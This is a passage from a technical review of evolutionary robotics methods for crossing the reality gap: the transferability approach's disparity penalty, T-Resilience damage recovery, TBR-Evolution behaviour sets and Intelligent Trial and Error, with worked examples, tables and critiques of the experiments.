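One way to judge a surrogate model is by the correlation between predicted and exact disparity. A hypothetical linear correlation of 0.7 would mean that the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in disparity. That could be enough to guide a search, but it would not guarantee that any particular gait would transfer. A correlation can also be high mainly because the model separates hopeless gaits from reasonable ones, while the final choice depends on telling several reasonable gaits apart. The number of trials also matters, and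 Mouret and colleagues were limited to about ten on the real robot.

Disparity is probably easier to predict for a simulated target than for a real robot, where two runs of the same gait can differ because of starting posture or battery state. The inverse-distance formula does not allow for this variation. It returns exactly the measured disparity for any controller the robot has tried, so one run that happens to match the simulator closely makes similar gaits look safe until further trials outweigh it.

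The tests between simulators also covered three of the design choices. They compared calculating the behavioural distance from behavioural features with calculating it from whole trajectories, choosing controllers for trials at random with choosing the most different one, and including the diversity objective with leaving it out. The way the surrogate is calculated gives reasons to expect each choice to matter.

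A whole trajectory contains more information than three features and may distinguish gaits that cover the same distance at the same height. But it also contains many details unrelated to transfer. If these make all gaits look about equally far apart, the weights become nearly equal. With the same three tested gaits, whose disparities were 0.05, 0.40 and 2.0, a candidate at distances of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 would get a prediction of 0.69, and one at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 would get 0.95. The earlier candidates, whose distances varied more, had predictions of 0.18 and 1.84. A few well-chosen features can therefore be more useful than a complete record, provided that they reflect what the simulator gets wrong. If a shuffling gait and a stepping gait have the same three features, the surrogate model has to give them the same prediction, even if the simulator is wrong only about shuffling.

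Random selection is likely to send several similar gaits to the robot, because an evolving population contains many near-copies. This uses up trials and distorts the weighted average. Suppose a candidate is equally far from two tested gaits, one with a disparity of 0.05 and the other with a disparity of 2.0. Its predicted disparity is about 1.03. If the robot then runs a near-copy of the first gait and the disparity is again 0.05, the prediction falls to 0.70, although the new trial has added almost no information about the candidate. Picking the most different controller spreads the measurements out and reduces this effect, but the extra trials may go to odd gaits that the final choice would never include.

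Without the diversity objective, selection tends to collect controllers around whichever tested gait had the lowest disparity, since predicted disparity is lowest there. A new type of gait starts with a prediction near the average and may disappear before the robot has tried it. In the earlier example, C would have been lost this way, because A dominated it on the other two objectives. However, not every form of the method needs the diversity objective. The shorter account by Mouret and colleagues lists only fitness and transferability as objectives, with variety coming from the choice of trials. The gait in that case had only two adjustable numbers, many good solutions existed, and the search was unlikely to overlook them all.

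### When the method avoids the best real controller

Koos and colleagues concede that the method can avoid the controller that would perform best on the robot. One reason is that the simulator may underrate that controller, as it did the shuffling gait in the earlier invented example, which walked 40 cm in simulation and 120 cm in reality. Such a gait scores poorly on both main objectives.

The search may discard the shuffle even after a physical trial. The diversity objective might keep it in the population long enough for the robot to try it, and the experimenters would then see the robot walk 120 cm. But the algorithm uses the trial only to measure disparity. It would record a large disparity, raise the predicted disparity of similar gaits and move the search away from the best result so far. Experimenters can avoid losing the gait by recording real fitness in every trial, but the search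 would still not try to improve it.

The method can also reject a controller that does well in both simulation and reality if its behaviour differs between the two. Suppose one gait walks 100 cm in simulation and 130 cm on the robot, while another walks 95 cm in both. Measured by distance, the first has a disparity of 30 cm and the second has none. A strict limit on disparity selects the second gait, which walks 35 cm less on the robot. The disparity has no sign, so walking farther than predicted counts against a controller as much as falling short by the same amount. When the measure compares whole paths, a gait can also be rejected for curving to the left when the simulator predicted a curve to the right.

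A surrogate model of the signed error could in principle deal with both problems by raising the estimated fitness of gaits that the simulator underrates. But it would have to predict the size and direction of the error accurately enough to rank gaits, which involves much of the difficulty of predicting real fitness. By contrast, the search needs only a rough idea of where the errors are large to avoid a bad region.

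How much these omissions matter depends on what the experimenter needs. Mouret and colleagues expect the best real gaits to be finely tuned, like the best simulated ones, and they aim for a simpler gait that works about equally well in both settings. On their four-legged robot, the method found such gaits but missed the best one in both simulation and reality. This trade-off is reasonable if the simulator is accurate for some gaits that are good enough. Otherwise, every gait with a low disparity will also have a low fitness, and more trials will only confirm this. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) makes a similar point about soft robots, whose flexible bodies are hard to simulate: the model's accuracy still limits what the design process can achieve.

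## Tests of the penalty on a wheeled and a four-legged robot

Koos and colleagues tested the transferability approach on an e-puck, the small wheeled robot that O'Dowd and colleagues had used for their swarm, and on the four-legged robot. The e-puck's controller had 35 adjustable numbers and either solved its task or failed. The four-legged robot's gait had only two adjustable numbers and was scored by the distance the robot walked. The approach found working controllers for both robots, using an average of about six physical trials on the e-puck and about 11 on the four-legged robot. How much the penalty contributed to this success is less clear, because some of the rival methods had only one chance on the real robot.

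### The T-maze

The e-puck's task was based on Jakobi's T-maze, where the robot has to turn towards the side where it passed a lamp. Koos and colleagues ran each method ten times. The simulation-only method evolved controllers in the simulator and copied the best one to the robot. Local search adjusted such a controller on the robot. The noise-based method imitated Jakobi's minimal simulations by randomly varying the simulator during the search.

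| Method | Use of the real robot | Runs that solved the real maze |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | Final controller only | 3 of 10 |
| Simulation, then local search | Adjustments to the final controller | 3 of 10 |
| Noise-based method | Final controller only | 3 of 10 |
| Penalty | About 6 trials during the search | 10 of 10 |

The difference between three successes and ten is unlikely to be due to luck. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand (Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts).

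However, the runs stopped as soon as a controller solved the real maze. A run with the penalty could therefore fail on the robot several times and still count as a success, while a run in simulation alone had only one attempt. The T-maze experiment also did not test the last step of the method, in which the experimenter picks a controller from the final population by its predicted disparity, because each run ended once a robot trial had shown which controller worked.

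Local search also made several attempts but did no better than simulation alone. Its attempts were all close to one controller. If that controller relied on an error in the simulator, its neighbours probably did too, and a few small steps cover only a few of the possible changes to 35 numbers. The trials with the penalty covered controllers that behaved differently from one another, and that variety may have mattered as much as the disparity predictions.

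### Robustness in simulation and success on the robot

Koos and colleagues also ran the winning controllers in variants of the simulation. Those evolved with the noise-based method solved 83 per cent of the variants, and those evolved with the penalty solved 19 per cent. On the real robot, the noise-based controllers mostly failed, while the controllers evolved with the penalty all succeeded.

If the real maze had been a typical variant, about eight of the ten noise-based winners should have solved it. Only three did, so the real robot either resembled one of the hardest variants or differed from the simulator in a way the variants didn't cover. The penalty-based winners are weaker evidence on this point, because each had already solved the real maze when the run stopped. They may have been fragile controllers that happened to suit this robot, and the experiment gives little reason to expect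 them to keep working if the robot or the maze changed.

A controller that solves most simulated variants of a maze can still fail in the real one, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that an experimenter varies corridor width and sensor noise, but the simulated wheels always respond instantly, while the real ones take a fraction of a second. One controller copes with every width by making sharp, late turns. It solves nearly all the variants but hits the wall in reality because the real wheels respond too late. Another controller turns early and gently, which works only in corridors of about the standard width. It fails in most variants but solves the real maze, whose corridors have that width. Varying the width more would make the first controller look even better without improving its chances on the robot.

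Controllers evolved under a single condition are usually not robust. In Pinville and colleagues' simulated T-maze, such controllers solved a median of only 3 out of 180 conditions. Controllers evolved with their version of Jakobi's noise-based method, which drew ten new conditions at random in each generation, solved a median of 153, or 85 per cent. This is close to the 83 per cent in Koos and colleagues' test, although the tasks and conditions were different. The method seems to have produced robust controllers within the simulator in both studies.

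In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) argue that simulators should estimate how reliable their predictions are. They suggest simulating the same controller many times with different values of quantities such as friction, and measuring how much its fitness varies. In the T-maze, this measure would have given high confidence to the noise-based winners, most of which failed, and low confidence to the penalty's winners, which worked. It might do better for a walking robot if friction is the main source of error, but the experimenter would have to know that beforehand. They also suggest a shared database of simulated runs and the corresponding results on real robots, which wouldn't require guessing what to vary.

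### How fair the noise-based comparison was

Jakobi's own controller solved the real maze in all 60 runs on a Khepera, so three successes out of ten is a surprisingly poor result for his method. Koos and colleagues had to re-implement it from incomplete descriptions, and a version that varies the wrong things, or varies them too little, can fail where the original would have succeeded. Still, the result supports Mouret and colleagues' complaint that Jakobi left no general procedure for choosing what to vary.

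The noise-based method may also have needed a longer search, and Koos and colleagues cite experiments by Pinville and colleagues on this point. In those experiments, a run of the Jakobi-style search counted as successful when its best controller solved at least 150 of the 180 conditions. Twelve of 20 runs succeeded within 3.8 million simulated evaluations, with a median of 1.2 million among the successful runs. But doubling the budget from 1.9 to 3.8 million evaluations did not significantly change the results. For the e-puck, a longer search would probably have raised the share of solved variants above 83 per cent. Whether it would have helped on the real robot depends on whether the variants covered the simulator's actual errors.

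### A gait with two adjustable numbers

The four-legged robot came from a Bioloid construction kit and had two motors in each leg. A motion-capture system tracked its position, and Bullet, a widely used physics engine, simulated it. In the account by Mouret and colleagues, the commanded angle of motor i at time t was

angle(i, t) = 75° × [dir(i) × p₁ − p₂ × sin(2πt − φ(i))]

The search could change only p₁ and p₂, which both lay between 0 and 1. The number p₁ set the angle around which the joints swung, and p₂ set how far they swung. The term dir(i) was 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, so the two diagonal pairs were offset in opposite directions. The phase φ(i) was zero for the upper joint of each leg and 90 degrees for the lower one, which kept the lower joint a quarter of a cycle behind.

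With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.4, for example, the joints of the front-right leg swing between −15 and 45 degrees, and those of the front-left leg between −45 and 15. The program cut off any command beyond 75 degrees in either direction. The fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds.

Gaits found in simulation alone averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot. Gaits found with the penalty averaged 906 mm and 848 mm. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis summarise the result as a difference in fitness of less than 10 per cent with the penalty and more than 100 per cent without it. The second figure makes sense only as a percentage of the real distance, because even a robot that stood still would fall short of the simulated distance by only 100 per cent. Calculated that way, the averages differ by about 7 per cent with the penalty and 215 per cent without it.

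The penalty produced good but not exceptional gaits. Mouret and colleagues regard gaits above 900 mm as comparable to hand-tuned ones, and the penalty's gaits averaged slightly less than that on the real robot. The best possible gait in simulation and the best gait on the robot each covered about 1,500 mm. Some individual runs beat the penalty's average. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* cites a solution from the transferability approach that walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality, and the best gait that Koos and colleagues report covered 1,132 mm in simulation and 1,099 mm in reality.

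### The conflict between simulated fitness and transfer

On average, gaits found with the penalty walked 388 mm less in simulation than those found using simulation alone, but 437 mm farther on the robot. These averages are consistent with Koos and colleagues' hypothesis that there is a trade-off between high simulated fitness and good transfer.

Some loss is expected, because selection favours errors that raise the score. If the errors were random and unrelated to the type of gait, they would shrink the advantage of the highest-scoring gaits but would not usually reverse it. On this robot the order did reverse, and the gaits that scored 1,294 mm in simulation travelled less than half as far in reality as those that scored 906 mm.

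The two groups are not a fair sample of fast and slow gaits, since physical trials had helped to choose one of the groups. Mouret and colleagues' map of the whole search space is better evidence, because it included gaits regardless of how any method had ranked them. The false peak in one corner shows that the simulator's errors were concentrated where the search tended to go. But the map also contained many gaits that covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, so a fast gait could still transfer well.

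Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe an extreme case, common in evolutionary robotics, in which a simulated robot "explodes": its joints separate and its main body flies off at high speed. A search that rewards distance will favour this over any real way of walking. They tried three physics engines, including Bullet, and found that none was notably more accurate than the others or free of the reality gap, so changing the engine would probably not have removed the conflict. The problem is not limited to legged robots. IRIDIA, a Brussels laboratory that studies robot swarms, reports that several neural-network methods did well in simulation but all gave unsatisfactory results on real robots.

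### Searching directly on the robot

With only two numbers to adjust, a search could plausibly do without a simulator. Mouret and colleagues therefore compared the penalty with methods that relied on the real robot in different ways:

- a small evolutionary search on the robot, with four gaits in each of five generations, or 20 trials in all
- local search on the robot, which took the best simulated gait and made ten small adjustments to it
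- a surrogate model that predicted real distance instead of disparity, using either inverse distance weighting or kriging

Local search significantly improved the gaits found in simulation alone, but they remained much worse than those found with the penalty. If a search has settled on the false peak in the corner of the map, ten small steps are unlikely to take it to the region where the simulator is accurate.

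The surrogate models of distance beat simulation alone but were not significantly better than the small search on the robot. This supports Mouret and colleagues' argument that a model built from a few trials cannot easily predict how far a robot will walk. The argument should apply even more strongly to complex controllers, because a controller with only two parameters is about the easiest case for such a model.

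The short account by Mouret and colleagues reports that the penalty obtained the best distance on the real robot, with a p-value of at most 0.006. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good.) Against the methods that ran directly on the robot, however, the full paper by Koos and colleagues claims only a p-value below 0.1, which does not meet the usual standard of 0.05. The four-legged experiment therefore gives good evidence that the penalty beats simulation alone, but only weak evidence that it beats a small search run directly on the robot.

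The penalty used about half as many physical trials as the 20 in the direct search, but it also needed a working simulator and about 8,000 simulated runs. For a gait defined by two numbers, an experimenter might reasonably prefer running nine more ten-second trials to building a simulator. The case for the penalty should be stronger with 35 numbers, because 20 trials are far too few to search that many directly.

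### Restarting the simulated search

The experiments lack a simple baseline. It would run the ordinary simulated search several times from different random starting points, try the best controller from each run on the robot, and stop when one works. This would need no surrogate model and would allow the search without the penalty as many robot trials as the search with it.

The figures that follow are not from Koos and colleagues but are simple arithmetic on their published results. If each independent winner has a probability s of solving the real maze, the probability that at least one of n winners solves it is

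P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With three successes in ten runs, the best estimate of s is 0.3. At that rate, six winners would include at least one success about 88 per cent of the time, and 11 winners about 98 per cent. Ten runs are too few to estimate s precisely, so the table also shows a lower and a higher value, both plausibly consistent with three successes.

| Success rate of one winner | At least one success in 6 | At least one success in 11 |
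|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 98% | More than 99% |

If each restart had a 30 per cent chance of success, restarting would take an average of 3.3 trials to reach its first success, while the penalty took about six. With a limit of six trials per run, restarting would succeed in about nine runs out of ten on average, and in all ten about 29 per cent of the time. An experiment with ten runs could hardly distinguish this from the penalty's perfect result. If the true chance were 10 per cent, restarting would take ten trials on average, and the penalty would have a clear advantage.

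The calculation assumes that every restart uses the same procedure and has the same chance of success, and that the experimenter can recognise a success on the robot. These assumptions are mild for the T-maze, where the robot either turns the right way or doesn't. They would be harder to justify if one lucky run could be mistaken for a reliable controller, but that doubt would also apply to the controllers selected using the penalty.

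The published figures for the four-legged robot permit a similar check. The ten gaits from simulation alone were nearly identical in simulated fitness, with a standard deviation of only 55 mm. On the robot, their standard deviation was 425 mm, which is larger than their average of 411. If no distance was negative, the farthest-walking gait must have covered at least

(mean² + variance) / mean = (411² + 0.9 × 425²) / 411 ≈ 807 mm

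The factor of 0.9 converts the usual variance estimate from ten runs into the variance of the ten runs themselves. Five gaits that hardly moved and five that each covered about 815 mm would have almost the same average and spread as the real results. Trying all ten winners and keeping the best would therefore have produced a gait close to the penalty's average of 848 mm, for about the same number of physical trials. This is only one group of ten, and another group might have contained no good gait. The bound fails if backward walking was recorded as a negative distance.

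Restarting uses fewer physical trials but more computing. Each search takes about 8,000 simulated runs, so 11 searches take about 88,000. Even if the simulator ran no faster than the real robot, one search would take about 22 hours on a single processor, and 11 would take about ten days. But independent searches can run at the same time on different processors, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis already expect simulators for evolutionary robotics to run many copies at once. With a slow simulator, such as one that models fluids, 11 searches could require too much computing, and the penalty would have the advantage of needing only one.

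The two methods should differ most when controllers optimised only in simulation almost never work on the robot. If only one in a hundred worked, 11 restarts would find a success about 10 per cent of the time, and later searches would not use the results of earlier failures. With the penalty, a failed trial steers the search away from similar controllers. Neither experiment tested such a hard case. Even in an easier case, an experimenter could measure the value of the predictions by running the penalty method with the measured disparities shuffled among the tested controllers. This version would keep the varied trials and the stopping rule, so any advantage the original method had over it would come from what the surrogate model had learned.

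## Using the penalty for damage recovery and sets of behaviours

The penalty should help most when controllers evolved only in simulation almost never work on the robot. This happens when a robot has just lost a leg but its simulator still has all six. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) treats such damage as an unusually large simulator error. Its method, T-Resilience, keeps a simulator of the intact robot and penalises gaits that no longer behave as the simulator predicts.

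### Recovering without a diagnosis

The estimation-exploration algorithm has to identify the damage before it can look for a new gait, whereas T-Resilience only has to learn which gaits the damage affects. If one leg has snapped, the simulator may still be accurate for gaits that hold that leg in the air, use the robot's "knees", or are closer to crawling. Koos and colleagues expected T-Resilience to be faster than diagnosing the damage, though perhaps with slightly less efficient gaits.

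Their robot was a hexapod with three motors in each leg. Each joint followed the curve

angle(t) = α × tanh(4 × sin(2π(t + φ)))

where α sets how far the joint swings and φ sets when. The tanh function flattens the peaks of the sine wave, so each joint holds still for much of the cycle and the robot can steady itself. The two joints that raise and lower a leg shared one signal. Each leg therefore needed four numbers and the whole gait 24. Each number could take five values, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

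The search has the same three kinds of objective as the transferability approach, but several details differ:

- Disparity is the absolute difference between the forward distance in the simulator and the distance on the robot. The robot estimates the second distance itself, with a depth camera on its back.
- The surrogate model is a support vector machine, a regression method that copes well with many inputs. Its inputs record whether each simulated foot touches the ground at each time step.
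- The robot tries a gait picked at random from the population every 40 generations. Other ways of choosing made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

Koos and colleagues used the linear form of the surrogate model, so each foot contact raises or lowers the predicted disparity. If gaits that put weight on the front right leg keep failing, the model predicts a large disparity for gaits that use that foot, and the search moves towards gaits that keep it raised. Unlike the weighted average in the original method, a linear model can also predict disparities outside the measured range.

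One run simulates 100 gaits in each of 1,000 generations and uses 25 three-second trials on the robot. At the end, the program runs the gait that is fastest in simulation among those with a predicted disparity below 10 cm. It then keeps whichever gait went farthest in any of the trials. A tested gait that went farther than predicted can therefore still be chosen, although the search avoids similar gaits.

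### Tests on a damaged hexapod

Koos and colleagues tested the intact robot and five kinds of damage, running each method five times in each case. Their reference was a standard tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. The main competing method was local search, which started from a random gait and adjusted it directly on the robot. In 20 minutes, about as long as T-Resilience took, there was time for around 50 trials of local search.

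The table gives the median distance in cm covered in three seconds. The figures for local search and T-Resilience come from subtracting published differences, so rounding may have shifted them slightly.

| Condition | Tripod gait | Local search, 25 trials | Local search, 20 minutes | T-Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | 17 | 31 | 76 |
| Left middle leg unpowered | 26 | 27 | 28 | 61 |
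| End of front right leg halved | 25 | 16 | 27 | 45 |
| Right hind leg lost | 0 | 21 | 28 | 30 |
| Right middle leg lost | 15 | 19 | 23 | 65 |
| Right middle and left front legs lost | 10 | 27 | 35 | 45 |

When each method had 25 trials, T-Resilience was significantly better than local search in every case except the lost hind leg. When each had equal time, its lead was not significant for the shortened leg either, though five runs are few for detecting a difference of this size.

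Recovering from the loss of the hind leg was difficult because many fast gaits tip the robot over without it. About half of the 25 trials ended in a fall, and the program excluded them, leaving roughly a dozen measurements for the surrogate model. A fall is strong evidence that a gait does not transfer, so the program discarded some of its most useful results. Koos and colleagues suggest updating the simulator after damage this severe. The robot could first correct its self-model, as in Bongard's experiments, and then apply the penalty to the errors that remain.

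They also compared T-Resilience with two other methods. A policy-gradient method completed only two to four rounds of adjustment because it used so many trials to estimate which way to change the gait. A version of Bongard's self-modelling algorithm took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait in any of the four cases they tried. In some runs the self-model had the wrong body plan. In others the gait worked in the self-model but not on the robot, even when the robot was intact. The self-modelling algorithm had no penalty in its final search, so its failure is further evidence that a corrected simulator can still mislead a search.

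None of the methods compared with T-Resilience searched the intact simulator without the disparity objective and with the same number of trials. Since T-Resilience keeps the best gait the robot has tried, some of its success may come simply from trying 25 promising gaits. The experiment is good evidence for the whole method, but it does not isolate how much the predictions contribute.

T-Resilience penalises gaits that perform better on the robot than in the simulator. This is normally a drawback, but here it unexpectedly helped with errors in measuring distance. The camera sometimes overestimated how far the robot had moved, and local search found gaits that made the overestimate very large. T-Resilience avoids these gaits because it treats the difference between the inflated reading and the simulator's prediction as a disparity.

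### Evolving hundreds of gaits at once

A robot that can only walk straight ahead has little practical use. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* describes TBR-Evolution, which searches for a set of gaits that each take the hexapod to a different point in three seconds. A planning program can then chain these gaits to follow a path. TBR-Evolution keeps the many turning gaits that an ordinary search for a straight gait finds and discards.

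The search compares each gait with the 15 gaits that end closest to it in simulation, and it has three objectives:

- a large average distance between its endpoint and theirs, which spreads the set over the ground around the robot
- few neighbours that finish facing more accurately along the direction of travel, so that the next gait in a chain starts correctly
- few neighbours with a lower predicted disparity

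Disparity here is the distance between the simulated and the real endpoint. The simulator may be worse at turns than at straight walking, so an ordinary penalty could remove all the turning gaits. If disparity is compared only between neighbours, a turning gait is compared only with gaits that end in much the same place, and the search can keep the most predictable of them. The search compares each new gait with the nearest stored one and keeps the one with the lower predicted disparity. Once the predicted disparity is acceptable, it keeps the one with the better final heading.

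An earlier test in simulation, with no target robot and no disparity objective, showed that a set of this kind would need the penalty for gaits that ended far away or directly to one side. These gaits often relied on inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements that a real robot could not.

In the experiment with the physical robot, the search ran for 3,000 generations with one robot trial every 50 generations, or 60 trials in all. Each run took about two and a half hours, and the median number of gaits produced was 375. To check the sets from five runs, the experimenters divided the area around the robot into 30 regions and ran the gait with the lowest predicted disparity in each. The median error was 13.5 cm. More than half the tested gaits ended within 15 cm of their simulated endpoint, and three quarters within 20 cm, but every run also had some very large errors where the surrogate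 model was wrong.

These errors are considerable for movements of 20 to 60 cm. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* describes them as modest given the robot's size, its loose joints and the precision of its camera. A planner could also correct for them by measuring the robot's position after each movement and choosing the next gait accordingly.

The experimenters compared the set with single gaits evolved under the ordinary penalty for one target, 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. The table shows how the single gaits' error fell with more trials.

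| Physical trials for the single gait | Error (cm) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 15.6 |
| 14 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 |

This is useful evidence about the penalty itself, because its predictions should improve as the robot tries more gaits. However, the search also ran for 50 more generations between trials, so the trials may not account for the whole improvement. With only five runs, none of the differences between the single gait and the set was statistically significant.

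TBR-Evolution produced a set of 30 gaits from 60 trials, or two trials per gait. The set had an error of 13.5 cm, compared with 23.4 cm for a single gait learned on its own with two trials. TBR-Evolution is more accurate at this rate because each trial informs predictions about every gait in the set. For three or four precise movements, running 20 trials on each would probably be better.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* also claims the method is about 25 times faster than evolving each gait separately. This figure assumes 100 to 150 gaits in a typical set are accurate enough to use. The experimenters tested only the most promising gait in each region, so applying the same success rate to the others is optimistic.

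### A humanoid that falls easily

Applying the penalty to a two-legged robot is harder because small irregularities in its step can make it fall. Oliveira and colleagues controlled their DARwIn-OP humanoid with central pattern generators, simple circuits that produce rhythmic motor commands with little computation. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* lists the study as a success of the transferability approach, using at most 25 tests on the physical robot. That brief mention doesn't report a walking speed or compare the gaits with ones from simulation alone, so it shows that the method can be used on a humanoid but not how much the penalty helped.

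### Building a map of gaits before the damage

T-Resilience starts a new search after every injury. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) present Intelligent Trial and Error, which does nearly all the computing before the robot is deployed and replaces the penalty with predictions of real performance.

The first stage uses the MAP-Elites algorithm to build a map of gaits in simulation. The map has six dimensions, one for each foot, which measure the share of time that the foot spends on the ground. Each dimension has five levels, so the map has 15,625 cells, and each cell stores the fastest simulated gait of its type. The program repeatedly picks a stored gait, alters it at random and simulates the result. If the new gait's cell is empty or holds a slower gait, the program stores the new gait there. After 40 million simulated gaits, which took about two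 weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it starts trying gaits from the map. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, estimates how far the real speed differs from the simulated speed. The prediction for gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(r − p)

Here P(x) is the simulated speed stored in the map, r lists the real speeds of the gaits tried so far, and p lists their simulated speeds. K contains the correlations between the tested gaits, with an allowance for measurement noise, and k contains the correlations between each of them and x. The correlation between two gaits falls with the distance d between their positions in the map:

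correlation = (1 + √5 d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) × exp(−√5 d/ρ)

where ρ sets how far the influence of a trial extends.

The robot next runs the gait whose predicted speed plus an uncertainty bonus is highest. It stops once a tested gait exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed predicted for any gait in the map.

This approach partly answers the objection that a few trials cannot teach a model to predict real fitness. The map already contains the simulator's estimate, so the Gaussian process only has to learn a correction across six dimensions. Cully and colleagues also applied standard Bayesian optimisation, which fits the same kind of model, directly to the 36 numbers that defined a gait, and found no working controllers.

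### When a badly simulated gait works well

Unlike a disparity, the difference between r and p has a sign. Suppose a robot has tried three gaits that lie far apart in the map. Gait A was much slower than predicted, B was much faster, and C was about as fast as predicted.

| Tested gait | Simulated speed (cm/s) | Real speed (cm/s) | Signed difference | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −30 | 30 |
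| B | 20 | 35 | +15 | 15 |
| C | 25 | 24 | −1 | 1 |

The map also contains three untried gaits, A2, B2 and C2. Each is at a distance of 0.55 from the tested gait with the same letter and 5 from the other two. With ρ = 1, these distances give correlations of about 0.8 and zero. If measurement noise is negligible, the predicted real speed is the simulated speed plus 0.8 times the signed difference of the nearby tested gait. The predicted disparities are calculated with the transferability approach's weighted average.

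| Untried gait | Simulated speed (cm/s) | Predicted disparity (cm/s) | Predicted real speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 38 | 29 | 38 − 24 = 14 |
| B2 | 22 | 15 | 22 + 12 = 34 |
| C2 | 26 | 2 | 26 − 0.8 ≈ 25 |

Both methods avoid A2, provided that the penalty's limit on disparity is below 29, but they rank B2 differently. In a search that penalises disparity, C2 dominates B2 because it is faster in simulation and has a lower predicted disparity. Intelligent Trial and Error ranks B2 first because the trial of B showed that the simulator underestimates this type of gait.

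The method can use a gait that turns out to be faster than predicted, but it is not designed to search for one. If the six gaits were the whole map and the robot had tried none of them, it would begin with A, which has the highest simulated speed. After A failed, it would try C2, the next highest. If C2 walked at about 25 cm per second, the robot would stop there, because no other gait would have a higher predicted speed, and it would never test B. A larger bonus for uncertainty would not change the order, since all the gaits far from A would be equally uncertain.

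The simulator also determines which gaits enter the map. If it underestimates a good gait's performance, a worse gait of the same type may take its cell, and then the robot cannot try the good one. The six-dimensional map reduces this risk by keeping thousands of types, including slow ones that a search for simulated speed alone would discard.

### Results with the map

Cully and colleagues tested a hexapod in six conditions. They built eight maps and ran the method five times with each map in each condition, for 240 runs in all. The table gives speeds in cm per second, and the range covers the middle 90 per cent of runs.

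| Condition | Tripod gait | Intelligent Trial and Error, median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 24 | 32 | 26–36 |
| One leg shortened by half | 4 | 24 | 18–31 |
| One leg unpowered | 3 | 22 | 18–26 |
| One leg missing | 4 | 21 | 17–26 |
| Two legs missing | 5 | 17 | 12–24 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 12 | 30 | 21–33 |

In the four damage conditions, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The slowest few runs needed 16 trials or more. On the intact robot, three trials were usually enough.

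T-Resilience had reached about 22 cm per second on a similar hexapod with a missing middle leg, so the newer gaits were no faster in that case. The newer gaits also had 36 adjustable numbers instead of 24, so the speed comparison is imperfect. Recovery time clearly improved, falling from about 19 minutes to about one. The map takes two weeks to compute, but this is done only once for each robot design.

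The same method worked on an eight-jointed robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues jammed joints or gave them a permanent offset, in 14 combinations. The arm usually got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in less than 30 seconds, with fewer than ten trials.

### From disparity to predicted performance

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe Intelligent Trial and Error as a search for solutions that perform well both in simulation and in reality. It does tend to find such solutions, because a gait must be fast in simulation to be tried early. But the method does not reward agreement between simulation and reality for its own sake.

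By 2017 the same research group had combined the map with the idea behind TBR-Evolution. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report a method that builds a set of movements by simulating only the intact robot, then lets a damaged hexapod choose among them. A Gaussian process corrects the predictions after each movement, and a planning algorithm chooses the next steps based on the surroundings. TBR-Evolution used 60 trials to decide which movements belonged in the set, whereas the later method uses none at that stage and learns about the simulator's errors while the robot is working.

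In this line of work, predictions of real performance replaced the separate disparity objective, although Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis still called the transferability approach one of their most promising ideas. Two methods from 2025, ASAP and SPI-Active, also have no disparity objective. But both correct the simulator and neither keeps a set of diverse behaviours, so we cannot tell from them whether other researchers still use the penalty in its original form.

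## What makes physical trials hard to automate

Simulator correction, the disparity penalty and Intelligent Trial and Error all treat a physical trial as one step in a program. In the laboratory, that step includes putting the robot at the start, recording where it goes, detecting falls, and keeping the robot charged and working. At least one of these jobs usually requires a person or expensive equipment.

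### One trial from start to finish

Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, evolved a four-legged robot entirely in hardware and tried to keep human help to a minimum. The robot weighed 5.5 kg, and small motors could lengthen its legs. One evaluation went as follows:

1. The robot adjusts its leg lengths and lifts its feet one at a time into the starting pose of the new gait.
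2. It walks 1.5 metres forward, or for 15 seconds if it is slow.
3. It walks back with the same gait in reverse.
4. Motion-capture equipment records markers on its body 100 times a second, and the program averages the speed over the two directions. A sensor on the body measures how much it shakes and tilts.
5. If the robot has fallen or is not level at the end, the program pauses until a person puts it right.

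Walking back returns the robot to roughly where it started and evens out small mechanical differences between the left and right legs. The whole evaluation took up to about 60 seconds, at most half of it spent walking. A person still had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen or come too close to the edge of the test area.

A return walk is less useful when the experimenter wants to measure disparity, because the real and simulated robots have to start in the same pose and a gait that veers may not bring the robot back to it. On an open, even floor, the program can shift and rotate the recorded path to match the simulated start. That correction doesn't work in Koos and colleagues' T-maze, where the walls are part of the task. Somebody has to carry the e-puck back to the foot of the stem after each two-minute trial, or write a second controller that drives it there.

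Trials of the four-legged robot lasted only ten seconds, but motion-capture scanners had to track it throughout, so it could walk only within their field of view. If returning the robot to its starting position takes a minute, each trial takes 70 seconds in total, and six-sevenths of that time is spent on handling.

### Measuring the path with the robot's own sensors

On-board sensors would free the robot from the scanners, but most of them measure position badly. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, so the program has to add up its readings once to get speed and again to get position. A constant error b in the reading then grows into a position error of

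½ × b × t²

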